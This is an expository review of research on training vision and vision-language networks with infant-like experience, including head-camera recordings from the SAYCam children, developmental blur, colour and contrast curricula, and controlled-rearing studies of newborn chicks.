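In the main test, the network got a word, such as "ball", and had to pick the matching picture from four frames of Sam's recordings. It was right about 62% of the time across 22 words, compared with 25% for guessing. CLIP, which had learned from 400 million captioned pictures, did only slightly better. When the researchers shuffled the utterances among the frames before training, the network's score fell to about chance, so it had learned from the match between what Sam saw and what he heard.

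A learner with no body, then, can connect a few common words with what the things look like, using only a small part of one child's experience. But the test frames came from the same home as the training frames, so a network that picks out Sam's own ball may not have learned what balls in general look like. The network did worse on pictures of new objects against plain backgrounds, though still better than chance.

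Sam's recordings might also have been unusually easy to learn from. *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (Vong and Lake, 2025) repeated the experiment with automatic transcripts and recordings from Sam and the other two children in the SAYCam collection. Networks with several architectures learned to match words with objects from each child's recordings, although what they learned varied from child to child.

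### How often speech matches the scene

A parent who says "look at the ball" while the child is looking at one gives an ideal lesson. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience*, measured how common such moments are in 325 hours of recordings from 19 English-speaking children aged 5 to 36 months. They used CLIP to score how similar each utterance was to every frame recorded during it, and kept the highest score. They counted a score of at least 0.24 as a close match.

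In a test of the measure, 80 people matched utterances with frames, choosing from four options. They did better on pairs with higher CLIP scores and little better than chance on the lowest-scoring pairs.

On average, only 12.64% of adult utterances closely matched what the child was seeing, with some families near 8% and others near 16%. Adults often talked to each other, or about things elsewhere ("when we go back to Ohio, you'll see lots of cows"). If Sam's family was typical, about 4,700 of the 37,500 utterances in his recordings would have matched the scene closely, which makes the network's 62% more impressive.

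The true rate may be somewhat higher. Tan and colleagues counted only frames from the utterance itself, so they missed a ball that rolled out of view two seconds earlier. CLIP also crops the edges of each picture, and the transcription software got about a third of the words wrong. Other errors inflated the measured rate, as when "Should I get you a fork?" scored highly in a kitchen with no fork in sight.

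### Tests adapted from the NIH Baby Toolbox

In a larger project, *BabyVLM-V2*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a vision network and a small language model from scratch on SAYCam. They started with 478 hours of recordings from the three children, who were between 6 and 32 months old. To test the network, they adapted the visual parts of the NIH Baby Toolbox, a set of standard assessments that psychologists use with infants, released in February 2025. They replaced its cartoons with objects from the children's own videos. The table gives accuracy on six of the ten tasks.

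| Task | Guessing | Network trained on SAYCam | GPT-5 | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match objects by orientation | 33.3% | 96.4% | 96.0% | 94.5% |
| Match objects by small details | 33.3% | 92.8% | 94.5% | 100% |
| Remember which object is new | 25.0% | 90.8% | 99.9% | 97.9% |
| Count up to 12 objects | 8.3% | 47.3% | 69.1% | 99.1% |
| Find a named object in a scene | 25.0% | 37.8% | 85.2% | 87.3% |
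| Choose the picture that fits a word | 25.0% | 32.4% | 95.0% | 91.8% |
| Average of all scores | 31.8% | 63.9% | 87.6% | 93.0% |

(The paper's text gives the network's average as 55.2%, but the individual scores average 63.9%.)

The network is good at comparing pictures but bad at connecting them with words. Even its good scores came after training on thousands of examples of each task, which no child gets. It scored little better than chance on two tasks it had not been trained on, although one of them, choosing which of two objects someone has named, is nearly the same as choosing a picture for a word. On videos recorded by adults instead of infants, its average fell to 41.1%.

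Most of the network's difficulty with the vocabulary task must have a source other than the rarity of matching speech, perhaps the way this network learns. When Wang and colleagues replaced the parents' speech with captions that GPT-4o wrote for the videos, the score rose only from 32.4% to 34.3%. They had already used CLIP to discard frames that didn't fit the accompanying speech, a filter that children don't have.

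This result is compatible with the one from Sam's recordings because the vocabulary task is harder, with wrong options that resemble the right one in meaning or sound. The researchers can't yet say how far the network's performance is from a child's, because they expect their survey of children on the same tasks to take a couple of years.

### Learning that objects move as wholes

Before children can learn what to do with a cup, they have to tell it apart from the table it stands on. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) trained a network to do this without labels, using 868 hours of head-camera video from 34 children.

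The training task uses two frames, f₁ and f₂, between 150 and 450 milliseconds apart. The network gets all of f₁ but only 10% of the patches of f₂, and has to predict the rest. Training minimises

‖f₂ − f̂₂‖²,

where f̂₂ is the network's prediction. The full frame provides the appearance of everything in the scene, and the few patches from the later frame reveal how the objects and the camera have moved. To predict well, the network has to learn which parts of a scene move together.

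After training, the researchers can test hypothetical changes to an image. To find which pixels belong to a cup, they shift one small patch of it, compare the network's new prediction with its original one, and mark every pixel that moved with the patch. To judge depth, they give the network views from two positions, like those from a person's two eyes, and measure how far each point shifts between them.

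The network chose the further of two points more than 90% of the time. It found the outlines of objects about as well as several systems trained on large sets of human-drawn outlines. A version trained on only 132 hours of one child's recordings did about as well on most tasks, even when it went through the recordings only once and in roughly the order they were made.

V-JEPA2, a network that also learns from video without labels, scored close to 100% on most parts of a test of simple physics, such as what happens to an object when a hand pushes it or takes away its support. When the researchers trained V-JEPA2 on the children's videos instead of its usual, much larger collection, it no longer scored that high, but their own network did. Their network also became much worse when they hid equal parts of both frames. So a network may fail to learn from head-camera video because of how it learns,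 even if the recordings contain what it needs.

The physics test was lenient, because a prediction counted as correct if it was closer to the real outcome than the unchanged first frame was. The system also did not learn everything from experience, because Aw and colleagues wrote the procedures for finding objects and judging depth. They suggest that evolution may have given infants something equivalent.

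They also acknowledge that their network does not address named categories. It can separate a chair from the floor, but it was not trained to group a stool with an armchair. Still, it learned from video what would move if someone pushed it, which is a small piece of causal knowledge. First-person video shows the results of the child's own actions, so the network had some of the benefit of handling things, though it could not choose how to handle them.

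### The same few cups

Head-camera data also help researchers study whether seeing the same few objects thousands of times hinders learning. In an old diary study, the psychologist Carolyn Mervis found that three things dominated her one-year-old son's experience of ducks: a lifelike toy mallard, a soap dish and a Donald Duck sweet dispenser. She wondered how he could learn from these what a duck was.

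In *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets*, Ramirez, Clerkin and colleagues (2025) looked for the same pattern in recordings of 87 mealtimes from 14 infants aged 7 to 11 months. They identified every individual object from eight categories, such as cups, spoons and chairs, in 11,549 images. On average, an infant's most common object in a category accounted for 48% of that category's appearances, and the three most common for 78%. Yet infants of this age already look towards the right picture when they hear a familiar name, even if they have never seen the particular object it shows.

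The repeated views of an object varied, so the same cup appeared upright, on its side, in the sink and half hidden by a hand. The researchers linked images within a category when their overall colours were very similar, and found dense clusters with sparser links between them. They call this mixture "lumpy".

To test whether uneven exposure to objects helps networks learn, researchers built pairs of small training sets with the same number of pictures. A few objects supplied most of the views in one set, while all the objects supplied equal numbers in the other. One experiment used about 600 pictures and eight objects per category, so an even split gave each object about 75 views. Networks trained on the uneven sets were better at classifying new objects, by roughly four percentage points on average. This advantage held for three architectures, and for both computer models of objects and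 photographs of animals' faces.

The gain is small, but most researchers would have expected a loss. Repetition therefore seems to help rather than hinder learning, at least in small collections. The link to infants is indirect, because Ramirez and colleagues never trained a network on the mealtime videos, and they gave their networks a correct label with every picture. They also did not separate the effect of favouring a few objects from the effect of the particular clusters this produced.

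### Training with an infant's eyesight

Head cameras record sharp, colourful pictures, but a newborn's vision is blurred, nearly colourless and insensitive to faint contrasts. Some evidence from children born with cataracts suggests that this poor start is useful. After surgeons remove the cataracts, many of these children still have trouble recognising how the parts of a face fit together. This may be because they missed the blurry stage, but they also missed months of normal vision.

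In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) simulated how three aspects of eyesight improve from birth to the age of 25. They processed ordinary labelled photographs according to the network's "age", which in their main version rose by two months with each pass through the data.

For visual acuity, they blurred each picture with a Gaussian filter of width

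σ = 4 × (20/600) × w / (100x),

where w is the picture's width in pixels and x is acuity on the optician's scale, on which 20/20 vision is 1. For a picture 224 pixels wide, a newborn's acuity of about 20/600 gives a blur of 9.0 pixels, and 20/20 vision gives 0.3.

For colour, they mixed a grey version of the picture with the full-colour one:

I = (1 − S) × I_grey + S × I_colour,

where S rises from 0 at birth to 1 in adulthood.

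For contrast, they broke each picture down into waves of different frequencies and deleted every wave whose power fell below a threshold:

T = P β (1 − C) / max(⌊t/λ⌋, 1).

P is the power of the picture's strongest wave, t is age in months, C is contrast sensitivity as a share of its adult peak, and β and λ are constants. With β = 0.0001 and C = 0, waves with less than a ten-thousandth of the strongest wave's power disappear. With λ = 50, a network aged 150 months whose sensitivity had reached 0.9 would lose only waves with power below about a thirtieth of that cutoff.

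All the test pictures were sharp and in full colour. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on 1.5 million photographs had a shape bias of 0.34 on the cue-conflict images and labelled 63.0% of normal test photographs correctly. A version with a brief "childhood" had a shape bias of 0.70 and an accuracy of 65.0%. The main version reached a shape bias of 0.83 but lost about four points of accuracy. The version with the longest childhood reached 0.90, which is within the human range.

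Lu and colleagues claim the strongest reliance on shape yet reported, although Imagen's shape-bias score of 99% is higher. Because shape-bias scores have the problems that Kim and colleagues described, the result on IllusionBench is better evidence that the developmental networks rely on shape. In this set of pictures, the parts of a scene, such as trees or buildings, are arranged to form a larger shape. To name that shape, a network has to use the overall arrangement, which it can ignore in cue-conflict images. The best developmental network named the larger shape in 36.2% of the pictures, compared with 8.7% for the ordinary ResNet-50 and 14.3% for a ResNet-50 trained on repainted photographs. It also did better than GPT-4o and other much larger models of the time.

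The order of the stages also mattered. A network trained on the same mixture of blurred and clear pictures in random order chose shape less often. Gradient starvation could explain this, because a network that already classifies well by shape has little error left to correct, and so learns less from texture that appears later.

### Robustness and attacks

The developmental networks were also more accurate than ordinary networks on pictures they had not trained on. They were about twice as accurate under the strongest noise, blur and bad weather, and the advantage was larger for damage such as heavy compression. The gain on blur is unsurprising because these networks had trained on blurred pictures. The gains on noise and snow are better evidence of a general effect.

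Under the strongest projected gradient descent attack tested, accuracy rose from 11% for the ordinary network to 39%. These figures aren't comparable with the robust accuracies on RobustBench, because an attack that leaves an ordinary network with 11% accuracy must be weaker than the attacks used there. Some of the other "attacks" only added random noise, without searching for a harmful change.

Adversarial training worked well against the kind of attack used in training, but it did worse than developmental training under random noise and took 4.6 times as much computation. The results support the idea that showing a network pictures in a childlike sequence makes its boundaries less fragile, but they don't show that this could replace adversarial training as a defence.

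### How much blur explains

Blurring CLIP's test pictures was enough to make it classify them by shape more often, so blur might be the cause here too. Lu and colleagues tested this by letting only some aspects of eyesight mature and keeping the rest at the adult level throughout.

| What matured during training | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary training) | 0.34 |
| Acuity | 0.41 |
| Acuity and colour | 0.44 |
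| Contrast sensitivity | 0.73 |
| All three | 0.85 |

Blur alone produced about 14% of the full increase, and contrast alone about 76%. Each figure comes from a single trained network, so chance could explain the difference between 0.41 and 0.44, but not the much larger effect of contrast.

The effects of contrast and blur partly overlap, however. In most photographs, fine detail has much less power than the coarse layout, so deleting weak waves removes mostly fine detail. The contrast filter is in effect a blur that adapts to each picture and keeps its strongest patterns. The experiment shows that a plain Gaussian blur on this timetable does little, but it does not show how much of the benefit comes from losing detail in some other way.

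Cai, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, reached a similar conclusion about blur with networks that learned without labels. Their method, CATDiet, combines colour that grows stronger, blur that fades, and a training rule that favours similar features for neighbouring video frames. It has no contrast filter. On corrupted pictures of ten kinds of object, the error score was 90.8 after training on unaltered frames, 86.9 with blur alone, 84.8 with colour alone, 86.2 with only the neighbouring-frame rule, and 72.0 with all three.

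Order mattered in this study as well. Going from grey to colour gave 84.8, a random order gave 87.3, and going from colour to grey gave 94.1, which was worse than leaving the pictures unaltered.

Cai and colleagues then combined the two kinds of childlike experience by training four networks on about 35,000 frames from one SAYCam child, with the CATDiet stages taking up the first 30% of training. All four recognised more of the child's everyday objects than networks given standard training on the same frames, and made fewer errors on corrupted images of them.

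Their claim that the networks also have "human-like shape biases" is much weaker. Shape bias rose by 0.1 to 9.3 points and reached at most 45%, in a test with only three classes and a slightly different formula. On silhouettes, one network improved, one got worse and two stayed the same. Lu and colleagues' table suggests roughly this result for blur and colour without contrast.

### Chicks raised with a single object

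Researchers can't control everything a child sees, but they can with chicks, which walk and feed themselves within a day of hatching. In a 2013 study by Justin Wood, chicks hatched in darkness and then lived alone in chambers with screens for walls. For the first week, the only object they saw was a virtual one that turned back and forth through 60 degrees. Newly hatched chicks become attached to such an object and stay near it. In the tests, one screen showed the familiar object from a new angle and another showed an unfamiliar object, while a computer recorded where each chick spent its time.

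The chicks preferred their own object even from angles they had never seen, although turning it could change the image more than replacing it with the other object did. This result is hard to explain if recognition needs thousands of examples.

To compare networks with chicks, researchers built a copy of the chamber in a video game engine. For *Controlled-rearing studies of newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (2021), they recorded what a simulated animal would see as it moved around the chamber and trained convolutional networks on those images without labels. The networks, too, learned to recognise the object from new angles. *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (2023) reports the same result for transformers, which many researchers had thought needed especially large training sets.

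Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, also compared which viewing angles were hard for the chicks and for the networks. The networks that learned to treat views close together in time as views of the same thing came closest to the chicks' pattern of successes and failures. CATDiet's rule about neighbouring frames works the same way.

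Seeing one object for a week provides many thousands of images, so a network trained on those images may need no more experience than a chick does. But the researchers measured what the networks had learned by training a simple classifier on labelled views, while the chicks showed their preference without that training. The task also requires only telling one object from another, which a chick can do without forming a category such as "chair".

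In *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features*, each chick lived with one virtual object, shown either with surfaces or as a line drawing. The chicks recognised the objects with surfaces but not the line drawings. Three-year-olds can recognise an outline in a fraction of a second, but they have had three years of seeing surfaces. Recognising things by outline may depend on that experience, in which case newly hatched chicks fail with outline drawings just as AlexNet does.

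In all these comparisons, the network had no control over the images it received. *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (2023) describes artificial agents that moved around the virtual chamber, driven by a built-in reward for curiosity. They learned to stay near the object, as chicks do, but most of them recognised it only from familiar angles, while nearly all the chicks recognised it from new ones.

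Being free to move and choose what to look at was therefore not enough to make these agents see as chicks do. Touch can't explain the difference either, because the chicks saw the object only as an image on a screen. The remaining explanations are a difference in the learner, including whatever evolution built into the chick, or a flaw in the simulation. The agents also had to learn to see and move at the same time, while the passive networks, which only had to learn to see, did better on the same kind of views.
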